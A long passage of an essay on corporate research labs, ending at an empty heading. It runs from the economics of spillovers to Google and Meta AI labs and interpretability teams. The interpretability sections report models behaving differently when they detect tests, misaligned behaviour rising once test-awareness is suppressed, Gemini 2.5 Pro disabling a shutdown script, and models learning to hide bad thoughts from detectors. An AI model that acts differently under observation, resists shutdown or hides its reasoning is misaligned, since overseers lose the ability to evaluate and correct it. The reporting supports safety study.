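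Simply comparing a company's research with its rivals' patenting would understate the harm from spillovers, because both rise when a field becomes promising, even if each rival's patent hurts the company. The economists needed something that changed rivals' patenting without changing the promise of the field. They used tax credits for R&D, which differ between American states and make invention cheaper for some companies than for others.

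With this correction, each additional citation from a rival's patent was associated with about 0.2 fewer papers a year, and each additional citation from the company's own patents with about 0.3 more. By the economists' calculation, 0.64 of an internal citation was enough to offset one citation from a rival, and they found almost the same ratio for the company's market value. This ratio applies to an average rival, whose product lines overlapped with the company's by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a rival selling exactly the same range of products, the same estimates imply that about two internal citations would be needed (0.64 ÷ 0.3).

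The economists do not claim to have proved that internal use causes research or that spillovers reduce it. The tax credits correct only the estimate for rivals, so a promising field could still explain part of the link between internal use and research. Only 734 of the 2,781 companies that published ever cited their own papers in a patent. The others either used their research in ways that patents do not record or did it for other reasons, such as attracting good scientists.

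Both kinds of citation became more common over the period, but citations by rivals increased faster. Andrew Odlyzko, a former Bell Labs researcher, gave two examples of the change. Xerography, the process behind the photocopier, dates from 1937, and outsiders took so little interest in it that Xerox could still patent a range of related techniques around 1950. When IBM's Zurich scientists announced their superconductor in the 1980s, other laboratories made important further discoveries within weeks. In the break-even calculation, the company's share of the benefit had shrunk, and some of what it lost was helping competitors take its customers.

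### Narrower companies, foreign competition and outside ideas

Beginning in the 1980s, investors pressed large companies to sell businesses unrelated to their main one. By Nelson's argument, this should reduce research, because a narrower company has fewer uses for an unexpected discovery. The 2015 version of the study tested this using each company's sales in different industries. Going from the least narrowed tenth of companies to the most narrowed tenth was associated with a drop in papers equal to 87 per cent of the sample average. The link may not be causal, because a company in trouble may sell businesses and cut research at the same time.

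The 2015 version also linked growing imports from China to less research, lower R&D spending and a lower market value for published science, although patenting rose in the same companies. Other economists disagree about whether Chinese competition increases or reduces invention. Bloom and colleagues found that it increased patenting and R&D in Europe, while Autor and colleagues found that it reduced patenting in the United States. Chinese imports can hardly explain why DuPont turned toward existing products in the 1970s. The 2018 version discusses both causes but does not test them.

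Companies could also get more of their science elsewhere. Universities and other academic institutions did 23.8 per cent of American research in 1985 and 33.6 per cent in 2015. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let universities own and license inventions from federally funded research, and start-ups found it easier to raise money. In *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues found that companies in the 1920s and 1930s were likely to begin research when their inventions depended on sciences in which American universities were weak, especially if the companies were large and had few competitors. Stronger universities may therefore have given companies a reason to close their laboratories later.

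Antitrust policy may have had a similar effect. In the middle of the century, officials made it hard for large companies to grow by buying others, so a company that wanted to enter a new business often had to develop it in-house. Enforcement relaxed in the 1980s, and buying a start-up became a realistic alternative to running a laboratory. The timing fits this explanation, but it is weak evidence because so much else changed in the same decade.

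Impatient stock-market investors cannot be the main reason why companies without listed shares published less. Arora and colleagues found a decline in Europe too between 1997 and 2007, and papers fell at about the same rate in private companies as in listed ones. Critics of Wall Street most often blame shareholder pressure, and shares do change hands faster than they used to. In 1960 about 12 per cent of the shares on the New York Stock Exchange changed hands in a year. By 2010 turnover on American exchanges was about 300 per cent, which implies that investors held a share for four months on average. Ralph Gomory also told Arora and colleagues that IBM had played down its scanning tunnelling microscope to investors because it feared the share price would fall.

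Spillovers have the most careful statistical support of these causes, and the growth of outside research best explains how companies could use more science while doing less of it. The causes also reinforce one another. For example, foreign competition can push a company to sell its side businesses, which leaves it with fewer uses for its own discoveries.

### Universities discover, start-ups translate, large companies buy

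Economists call the resulting arrangement a division of innovative labour. Universities make discoveries, start-ups turn some of them into inventions, and large companies buy the inventions and develop them for sale. In one survey, 49 per cent of American companies that had introduced a new product between 2007 and 2009 said their most important one had come from outside the company. This specialisation might well be efficient, in which case a laboratory's decline would be no cause for alarm.

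In their 2019 review, Arora and colleagues argue that dividing research among specialists has drawbacks. University scientists gain more from an insight than from a working solution, and they often divide a practical problem into smaller ones that suit their disciplines. A corporate laboratory could put physicists, metallurgists and engineers to work on the whole problem. The laser began with a theory by a Columbia physicist and a Bell Labs researcher, but building lasers took skills that companies had, such as growing crystals. By 1963 industrial scientists were writing 71 per cent of American papers on lasers.

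Patents provide some evidence for this argument. Inventors were about 11 per cent more likely to cite a corporate paper than a university paper. This might be because companies choose more practical subjects, but a study by Michaël Bikard largely avoids this problem by comparing papers that reported the same discovery. It found that inventors were 23 per cent more likely to cite the corporate paper.

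Start-ups may also struggle to fill the gap. If buyers no longer pay for science alone, a start-up has to support itself until it has a patent or a product, which takes longer and adds risk. University inventors are sensitive to such changes in incentives. Norway once let professors own their inventions outright. When it gave most of the rights to universities instead, university researchers founded about half as many start-ups.

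Arora and colleagues also suggest that the loss of corporate laboratories may have slowed the economy. American output per hour grew by 2.82 per cent a year between 1920 and 1970, when the laboratories were expanding, and by 1.62 per cent between 1970 and 2014. This argument is the weakest part of their case, because much else changed between the two periods. The review also notes that companies still do research where they have an advantage, such as private data or special equipment, and its main example is AI.

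### Why drug companies kept publishing

Drug companies were an exception to the general trend. Their papers increased by roughly 23 per cent a decade from 1980 to 2006, and the market value of their science did not clearly fall. Life-science companies published about one paper per patent in the 1980s and between three and five later. But even drug companies published fewer papers in the most influential journals. One of them, Lilly, published 74 per cent more papers a year in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but 44 per cent fewer per dollar of R&D.

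The cholesterol drug lovastatin shows why science was profitable in this industry. In the 1970s Merck had a candidate drug that it had found by testing chemicals more or less at random. It lowered cholesterol, but nobody understood how it worked or what caused its side effects. Roy Vagelos, the head of research, gave priority to another group, which was trying to slow the body's production of cholesterol by blocking the enzyme that controls the slowest step. In 1978 the group found a soil fungus that made a substance that did this, lovastatin. Merck patented it the next year and won approval to sell it in 1987.

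Merck could turn an understanding of one enzyme into one product, and rivals find it hard to work around a drug patent, which is close to ideal for a company that wants to keep the benefit of its research. Drug companies also need publications to persuade regulators and doctors. They could also build on a great deal of public science, since the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, grew from $2.5 billion in 1980 to $29 billion in 2015. Few other industries have all these advantages.

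### What physicists and managers remembered

*Industrial R&D in transition* (Anderson and Butler, 2009) summarises more than 130 interviews from the American Institute of Physics study, held at 15 companies that were all among the largest American employers of physicists. At every company, people said that the emphasis had moved from research toward product development during their careers.

A manager who arrived at Kodak in 1982 found no link between research and the commercial side. Ten years later all research reported to the business units, and by 2003 the corporation itself paid for only 10 per cent of the work. Texas Instruments closed its central laboratory in 1997. By 2003 it was spending about $40 million a year on outside research, partly through groups of companies that paid universities to work on chosen problems. Kodak, 3M, Corning and Agilent still had formal rules that encouraged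 scientists to spend 10 or 15 per cent of their time on projects nobody had approved.

One Bell Labs physicist described spillovers much as an economist would. After AT&T's break-up, competitors could use each new way to send more calls down a wire, and capacity grew so much that prices collapsed. Anderson and Butler report that he concluded each paper on a technical advance was "in fact against the interest of AT&T".

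Scientists at Lockheed, the aerospace company, gave the opposite account. In the mid-1980s about fifty companies competed for government contracts, and good research could help win one. After a wave of mergers, there were often only two bidders for a major contract, and they shared much of the work, so neither gained by spending its profits on basic research. Competition can apparently encourage research if the customer rewards it, though it can also discourage research whose results rivals can copy.

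Anderson and Butler deliberately chose more companies with central laboratories rather than sampling at random. Half of the physicists had finished their doctorates by 1978, so many were comparing the present with their own youth. Several companies that had shortened the time horizon of their research in the 1990s had since lengthened it a little, so the study does not describe a steady decline. Managers did not agree on how much long-term work a company needs.

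### Was the post-war laboratory the exception?

All these comparisons start from a period of large central laboratories, which the historian David Mowery thinks was unusual. In *Plus ca change* (2009), he argues that the changes since 1985 revived much of the system American industry used around 1900, when companies bought many of their inventions from outside and worked closely with nearby universities. In 1870, inventors transferred 83 patents for every 100 the government granted, according to figures in the 2019 review.

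In Mowery's account, strict antitrust policy and heavy defence spending on science and high technology created unusually favourable conditions for the central laboratory after the Second World War. When those conditions weakened, companies went back to buying ideas. A fall in papers after 1980 may therefore be partly a return to normal, but a study that begins in that year cannot show this.

His argument doesn't fit every case, because GE and DuPont built successful laboratories well before the war. Post-war policy therefore cannot be the whole reason such laboratories existed. The age of the older system also doesn't prove that it worked well. DuPont, for example, failed with British rayon patents.

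## Google and Meta: AI research laboratories before and after ChatGPT

Artificial intelligence was an exception to the corporate retreat from scientific research. In the 2010s Google and Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, hired university researchers, gave them more computing power than a university could afford and let them publish their findings. In November 2022 the start-up OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that depended on the transformer, a neural network design Google's researchers had published in 2017. Google and Meta have since tied their laboratories' work more closely to their products.

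### Why the companies hired professors

In December 2013, Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, started a laboratory with Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who had worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories (SiliconANGLE, *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann Lecun exits company*, 2025). The laboratory, FAIR (now short for Fundamental AI Research), promised "open research for the benefit of all". According to *Zuckerberg's Former Top AI Researcher Goes Scorched Earth on Meta* (2026), LeCun felt no immediate pressure to develop a profitable product and recalled that "money was clearly not going to be a problem".

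Letting scientists publish helped companies hire them, because they could join without giving up their academic reputations. William Falcon, who did some of his doctoral research at FAIR, said in *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say* (Goldman, 2025) that the job was like a professor's "with a lot more compute" and a lot more money. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that the share of new AI doctorates going into industry rose from about 21 per cent in 2004 to almost 70 per cent in 2020. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22 per cent in 2000 to 38 per cent in 2020.

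The companies also needed absorptive capacity, the expertise to use research done elsewhere. Neural networks were improving quickly, largely through university research, and a company whose engineers had never trained one would have struggled to use the results.

Publishing also seemed fairly safe. A competitor that read a paper about training on a very large collection of text or photographs still needed the collection and the computers to use the method. Google and Facebook already had both, so they could expect to keep a good share of the benefit.

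### Google's hybrid model

Google did most of its research without a separate long-range laboratory. Three of its researchers, Spector, Norvig and Petrov (2012), wrote in *Google's Hybrid Approach to Research* that research should benefit users "within a few years at most". The same team would usually explore an idea, write near-finished software from the first day and help run the resulting service. Google's Research Team also ran large production systems, and staff moved between it and engineering. Welsh (2012) wrote that most research happened in the daily work of building products.

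Google divided work between engineers and researchers differently from project to project. Engineers invented MapReduce, a way to divide a calculation among many computers, because their own systems needed it. Researchers built Google Translate and then operated it. Engineers started YouTube's recommendations, which later moved to a research team that tried a deeper method. Unlike Xerox's Alto, none of these projects ended as a prototype that still needed a product group.

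Google divided long projects into shorter steps, each with measurable results and preferably some commercial value. Spector and colleagues compared this to hill-climbing, and admitted that it might fail if progress required large leaps in very different directions. Suppose the current method scores 100 and improves by 10 per cent a year, while a new one scores 40 and improves by 50 per cent. The new method is behind by 121 to 90 after two years and ahead by 135 to 133 after three, so a team that has to beat the existing product within two years will abandon the better method.

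Spector and colleagues also worried that researchers so close to products might miss developments elsewhere. Google tried to reduce that risk by hosting visiting professors and interns and by publishing research, and its output grew from 13 papers in 2003 to 279 in 2011. They were describing their own employer and did not compare its results with other companies', but they were unusually frank about the weaknesses of its approach.

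### DeepMind's independence

In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up that hoped to build general intelligence. DeepMind kept its name, its headquarters and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Google also had a research group in California called Google Brain. According to Fortune (2024), neither group was directly responsible for making products.

DeepMind's best-known scientific result is AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that more than two million researchers in 190 countries have used it. AlphaFold also won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of a Nobel Prize. Most of the benefit went to biologists and, eventually, patients. Google could afford the research because search advertising was very profitable,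 much as copiers had been for Xerox.

### The transformer

The published idea that most helped Google's rivals came from work on a practical problem, translation. The leading translation programs read a sentence one word at a time, so the calculation for the tenth word could not start until the ninth was done. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a network that compares every word with every other word at once. A 1,000-word passage needs a million comparisons, but a chip that does many calculations in parallel can finish them much faster than 1,000 consecutive steps. This made it practical to train much larger models on much more text.

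Google's researchers trained their best transformer translation model in three and a half days on eight graphics chips. Many laboratories could afford to repeat that, so Google's data centres gave it little protection from competitors. OpenAI built its GPT (generative pre-trained transformer) models on the same design.

Google also gained a great deal from transformers, which it has used to improve its search engine since 2019 and which are the basis of its Gemini models. The Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users by August 2026, according to Pichai and Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. If the original project cost 10 million dollars and took five years to pay off, Google needed a return of about 16 million dollars to break even at a discount rate of 10 per cent. The research must have repaid its cost many times over, but it also helped create Google's most dangerous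 competitor.

"Attention Is All You Need" came out of Google in 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit laboratory with nothing to sell. Five years later, people were asking ChatGPT, which was built on the paper's ideas, questions they would once have typed into Google. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer had found that research costs a company more when the rivals who use it sell similar products. Google was now in that position, which gave its managers a reason to review papers more carefully before publishing them.

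### One laboratory instead of two

Google declared a "code red" after ChatGPT's release because it feared for its search business. In April 2023 it merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind, which now includes the company's interpretability team. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said combining the researchers and giving them Google's computing resources would speed up progress.

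Both groups had been competing for the same scarce chips, and Google needed one very large model, so there was a good case for merging them. But the merger also gave DeepMind an urgent product to build. Goldman judged in 2025 that the merged laboratory focused more on Gemini and less on foundational research than its two predecessors had. Hassabis described the change with more pride in 2026, telling staff that they had become "the AI engine room of Google".

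### New limits on publishing

In April 2025, seven unnamed current and former Google DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that the company had made its vetting of papers stricter and added bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They said it held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one told the newspaper, as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

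Staff also said that the company had held back work that reflected badly on Google's models and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. This complaint is more serious than a six-month delay, which protects a commercial lead only temporarily, because suppressing unfavourable results misleads other scientists.

According to a summary by Berkowitz, DeepMind replied that telling researchers early what they could publish saved them wasted effort, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year. DeepMind did not dispute the extra review in that reply. The reply is also consistent with the other reports, because a laboratory can publish hundreds of papers and still withhold the few that would most help a competitor. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports that a former researcher saw a broader change and told the Financial Times that the company now "cares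 more about product".

### FAIR before the cuts

FAIR's position had begun to weaken before ChatGPT. In 2022 Meta moved the laboratory into Reality Labs, its division for virtual and augmented reality, and many researchers left. FAIR then restored Meta's reputation in AI by releasing Llama, a language model that other people could download and run themselves, in February 2023 and Llama 2 that July.

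This success did not give FAIR control of the next model. More than half of the 14 people who wrote the first Llama paper had left within six months of its publication, and The Information reported that a dispute with another Meta team over computing power was a cause. Two of them co-founded the French company Mistral. A product group called GenAI took over Llama, and in January 2024 Meta combined FAIR with that group.

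Goldman spoke to seven former employees in April 2025, and one of them said FAIR was "dying a slow death". Several thought that Meta had steadily moved resources away from open-ended research and that FAIR got less computing power than the product teams. Meta would not discuss how it divided computing power, but said that it was strongly committed to FAIR and that working closely with GenAI sped up decisions. LeCun called the change "a new beginning" and argued that FAIR could return to long-term work with GenAI responsible for products.

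Some former staff agreed with Meta. Falcon thought FAIR had enjoyed a "honeymoon period" and that a return to products was natural. Erik Meijer, whose team Meta had laid off in 2022, wanted companies to fund basic research at universities and keep their own laboratories close to product teams. This is nearly the hybrid model Google had described a decade earlier.

LeCun's "new beginning" lasted only a few months. GenAI's Llama 4, released that April, disappointed outsiders. Zuckerberg responded by investing more than 14 billion dollars in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hiring its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang. In June he put FAIR and the product teams into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Wang, according to a memo obtained by Fortune (2025). Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence*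 reports that another memo, in August, still assigned FAIR long-term projects and basic science. Responsibility for the models went to a new group called TBD Lab.

That autumn The Information reported, citing anonymous sources, that FAIR's papers now had to pass an additional review. Some researchers saw this as a restriction on their freedom, and LeCun reportedly raised the possibility of resigning as chief scientist. A Meta spokesperson responded, "we have not prevented researchers from publishing", according to heise online's *FAIR*. Both accounts can be true, since a review can slow down or discourage publication without preventing it.

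### The October cuts and LeCun's departure

On 22 October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in FAIR, product-related AI and infrastructure, but none in TBD Lab, which was still hiring, the company confirmed to the Associated Press (*Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more*, 2025). Just under 3,000 people remained in Meta Superintelligence Labs (Buntz, *Meta cuts 600 AI roles months after reports of $100M+ offers*, 2025), so about one in six had lost their positions. Meta did not say how many of the 600 jobs were in FAIR.

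Wang justified the job cuts by saying that a smaller organisation would decide faster. "Fewer conversations will be required to make a decision," he wrote in a memo seen by Axios and reported in *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025). He added that he expected most of those affected to find other work inside Meta.

Salaries are unlikely to have been the main reason. FAIR had about 1,000 staff in early 2025. Even if each cost Meta $1 million a year, the total would have been $1 billion, or about 1.5 per cent of the $65 billion that the company was prepared to spend on AI infrastructure that year. Computing power was harder to spare, because a chip running a FAIR experiment can't train a product model at the same time. People familiar with the unit told CNBC that FAIR and the product teams competed for computing power. Bell Labs' physicists, by contrast, had never needed a large part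 of the telephone network for their experiments.

LeCun announced his departure four weeks later. He said he was starting a company to continue his research on systems that learn how the physical world works from video and other data. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup* reports that in his public statement he thanked Zuckerberg, named Meta as a partner, and argued that independence would let the work reach industries outside Meta's business. Nelson had made a similar point in 1959 about companies that work in only one field.

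LeCun was less polite in January 2026. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarises an interview in which he complained that product teams had ignored "really cool stuff" from researchers and chosen safe, proven methods. But he also disagreed with Meta about which research to do. He considers language models a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence, and Meta was investing billions in them. A company can value basic research and still decline to fund a scientist who thinks its main strategy is wrong. LeCun also had a new venture to promote. According to Smith (2025), he was already in talks with investors at a valuation of about 3.5 billion dollars, which suggests that he did not need a large company to pay for long-term work.

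### Both laboratories in late 2026

In early August 2026, Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had joined DeepMind in its early days, took over and reports directly to Pichai, but without the title of chief executive. Officially, Hassabis wanted time for science and the larger questions about advanced AI.

Three DeepMind engineers saw the change in reporting line as a loss of independence, telling Nolan (2026) for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. A Google spokesperson denied this and said the laboratory would keep its separate leadership and research autonomy. The reporting line did change, but the practical effect is not yet clear. A week earlier, the Financial Times had found that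 most of the original AlphaFold authors had been given other work within the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*.

The engineers also blamed Google for neglecting models' ability to write software, which had left Gemini behind its competitors. In a single week in June, Google had lost Jumper to Anthropic and Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to OpenAI. Publication rules cannot stop knowledge from reaching competitors in this way. Google's models recovered in the autumn, and in late October the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index. Google had begun work on Gemini 4 before the reorganisation, so the new structure does not fully explain the recovery.

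TBD Lab is now the centre of research at Meta. The Financial Times' *Inside Alexandr Wang’s bid to revive Meta’s AI edge* reports that about 100 researchers work there behind doors that need special badges, and that Wang favours keeping more models proprietary. In *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*, Hale (2026) reports that Dawn Song, who became Meta's head of AI research in June, wants agents that are "economically valuable". In October the company released Muse Wonder, which it built for "personal and professional agentic tasks". Muse Wonder scored 44 on Artificial Analysis's index, where Anthropic's best model scored 65 in November, so Meta has not yet caught up with the leaders by turning toward products.

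Some of the long-term work is continuing outside both companies. On the day Hassabis stepped back, Google announced that Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, who created MapReduce, were leaving to start a company for research in machine learning, science and engineering. Google is a founding investor.

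## Interpretability teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Chris Olah was one of the first researchers to study the internal mechanisms of neural networks systematically. He did so at Google, then OpenAI, and then Anthropic, which he helped found in 2021. All three companies now have interpretability researchers. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had given up full understanding of models as its main goal, and Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. At OpenAI, one researcher has publicly defended the goal of full understanding.

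### Anthropic's search for the parts of a model

The early work, from about 2014 to 2020, was on networks that recognise images. Researchers found single neurons that responded to recognisable things, such as cars or wheels, and traced the connections between them. A car neuron became active partly because wheel neurons responded to the lower part of the picture. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tells this history in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*.

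Anthropic made interpretability central to its research from the start and turned to language models. Its researchers soon found simple mechanisms for copying text and continuing patterns, but most neurons responded to many unrelated words and ideas. The cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern spread over many of them. In May 2023, *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described the team's work at the time as laying a foundation, with superposition as the main obstacle. This was pure basic research, since nobody could yet use the results to make a model safer.

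Suppose a network has to represent three concepts with only two internal numbers. It could represent them as the arrows (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point as far apart as possible. A researcher who sees only that the first number is −0.5 cannot tell which of the last two concepts is present.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes a list x of the model's internal numbers, or activations, and turns it into a much longer list f of features, nearly all of them zero. It then tries to rebuild the original list from those features. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

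‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here x̂ is the rebuilt list, so the first term measures the error. The second term penalizes the use of features, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. In the small example, a well-trained autoencoder would have three features and describe the second concept as (0, 1, 0). Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature to work out what it means.

Anthropic used the method to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. Some were subtle, such as a feature for music that expresses discontent. The researchers also made a version of the model with a strengthened feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and it brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. But Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be 3 per cent at most.

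The team next traced how features affect one another. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which combines with "capital" to activate "Austin". The researchers found only a few such circuits by hand and expected a model to have millions.

### Amodei's deadline

Amodei wanted the research to produce something like a medical scan that would reveal whether a model tended to lie, seek power or give in to users trying to get around its safeguards. He would "bet strongly" on having a reliable one within five to ten years. But he thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so the scan might come too late. Anthropic therefore aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

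One exercise gave some evidence that interpretability methods were becoming useful. A group at Anthropic trained a fault into a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and several other groups tried to find out what was wrong. Some of the groups that succeeded made good use of interpretability tools. The exercise was easier than a real investigation because everyone knew there was a fault to find.

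Amodei also described a commercial use for interpretability. Some customers cannot use a system whose decisions they cannot explain, and in mortgage lending the law requires an explanation. He wrote that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", and that competitors who disliked this should invest more in the subject themselves. Encouraging rivals to do the research and profiting from being ahead of them are compatible aims if interpretability mainly prevents disasters that would hurt every AI company, but they conflict if a method becomes valuable enough to keep secret.

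### Google DeepMind tests the autoencoders

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It improved their design so that the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations more accurately with the same number of active features, but nobody knew how useful a given improvement was. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they learned little in the first six months about whether the method could describe a model understandably, and much more once they began using the autoencoders for specific tasks.

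One task was to tell from a model's activations whether a user had harmful intentions. The usual tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, published in March 2025, the team reported that ordinary probes were nearly perfect even on unfamiliar requests and that probes built from a few autoencoder features did worse. Autoencoders trained specially on conversations closed only about half the gap. The researchers had expected the autoencoder probes to cope better with unfamiliar requests, because using only a few features would give them fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

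The team got similarly poor results when it tried to remove chosen knowledge from models. The autoencoders were better at turning up things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal signals for whether it can recall facts about a particular person or place. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that the method is good for suggesting hypotheses, but simple tools beat it when researchers already know which concept they want. The team decided to spend less time on autoencoders, though it was careful not to call them useless.

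### Pragmatic interpretability

The wider change of direction followed in December. Under the new approach, a project starts from a long-term goal, such as being able to check whether future models are safe. Researchers choose a smaller problem that stands in the way, called a North Star. One such problem is that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. The researchers then find a proxy task, a measurable version of the problem they can work on with today's models.

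When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions, the rate had fallen to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic found a direction for "this is a test" by taking the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that suggested a test and on one that suggested a real user. When the group subtracted this direction from the model's activations as it worked, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

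This was a striking success for a very simple technique that needed one pair of prompts. Years of work on sparse autoencoders had not produced anything better for the purpose. The 8 per cent figure is uncertain, however, because the direction might also contain something related to bad behaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the misconduct. Nanda and colleagues considered this unlikely but said that researchers must check for it.

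They also recommend trying the simplest method first. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer that was about to shut down, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that the behavior came from confusion over two conflicting instructions. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They ended the investigation there, without examining the model's internals.

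Researchers in the programme may still explore a curious finding for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, but must then look for a task that tests whether it is true and useful. If there is none, they should usually try something else. Nanda and colleagues wanted their work to be useful within about ten years, and they particularly valued results within two to five, because very capable AI might arrive that soon.

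### Would Newton have passed the two-week review?

One reader of the post objected that this kind of reasoning steers people away from important discoveries. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. If they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years, they might have chosen different problems.

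The team conceded that this might be right. Its members disagreed about how much undirected research was worthwhile, and they thought part of the field should do it. But they believed that researchers' tastes already drew too many people to it, so one more researcher would do more good on practical problems. They also explained that the two weeks were a checkpoint, and that a researcher could decide to continue. Another reader defended the team more strongly, arguing that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work.

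Which side is right depends largely on how soon a great idea shows promise. Suppose one idea in 25 is great, and a researcher has a year. Someone who gives each idea six months can try two and has about an 8 per cent chance of finding a great one, assuming six months is always enough to recognise it. Someone who gives each idea two weeks can try about 25. If half of all great ideas show promise within two weeks, the chance rises to about 40 per cent. If only one in twenty does, it falls to about 5 per cent. Short trials are therefore much better for finding ideas that show promise early, and worse for finding ideas that take longer, like Darwin's.

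Lindsey's own way of working weakens the case for strict limits. He told Nanda's team that he finds objective tasks useful for checking a final result but not very helpful during the research. His group would experiment freely with an interesting behaviour until they understood it. Nanda and colleagues thought the group had special strengths that justified this approach and that most researchers should not copy it. But their best example of pragmatic interpretability came from this group, which relied heavily on curiosity.

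The computer scientist David Bau also defended curiosity when organisers of an interpretability workshop asked him about the post. His *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) compares the state of the field with a period of change among seventeenth-century Venetian glassmakers.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI made the most specific promise of resources. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, partly through interpretability. It promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years.

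The promise was smaller than 20 per cent of all OpenAI's future computing power. If the company's total doubled every year, an amount that was 20 per cent of it in 2023 would be 10 per cent a year later and 2.5 per cent after three years. The old levy on telephone bills, by contrast, had grown with the telephone business.

The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it and moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had at times struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised 20 per cent. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more closely with the rest of its research. Some interpretability research continued at the company.

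### Leo Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, answered the pragmatists within days. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he compared their methods to debugging a program by having it print occasional messages. Each message gives a little information, and the programmer can easily misunderstand the program. A debugger, which shows the program's whole internal state, often reveals at once that several assumptions were false. Gao thought researchers would need something similar to tell an honest model from one that was hiding its aims, because both might behave the same way.

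He also expected future AI to differ greatly from current models. A safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Researchers who know why a method works have a better chance of predicting which changes will break it.

Nanda's team had complained that the ambitious approach lacked good measures of progress. Gao replied that the approach had demanding ones. To test a proposed circuit, researchers can replace the activity of every part of the model outside it with that part's average activity. If the model still does the task, the circuit is enough to do the task. Every existing method scored zero on the strictest tests he could think of, so researchers had to start with weaker tests and gradually make them harder.

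As evidence of progress, Gao compared the team's work with a well-known result from 2022, when researchers explained how a small language model chooses the right name to finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. Each head had 64 channels, for a total of at least 1,536. Gao's team could explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

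Gao acknowledged that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team had trained new models with few connections to make them easier to understand. The method cannot be scaled up to the most capable models. Gao hoped it would lead to a fully understandable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and teach researchers how to do the same for GPT-2. By then, companies were selling models many generations beyond either. He admitted that full understanding might be impossible but thought the possible gain justified trying.

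One critic replied that nobody could hold all the detail of a large model in their head, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. The critic asked how this differed from pragmatic interpretability if the aim was only a better-supported answer. A supporter of Gao gave a better reason for the distinction. If developers train a model until a simple detector stops finding bad thoughts, the model may learn to hide them. Someone who understands what causes the thoughts can try to remove the cause.

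Gao said that his opinion did not necessarily represent OpenAI's interpretability team. His essay is therefore good evidence that ambitious work was continuing there, but weak evidence of how much the company's managers valued it.

### The Goodfire talks

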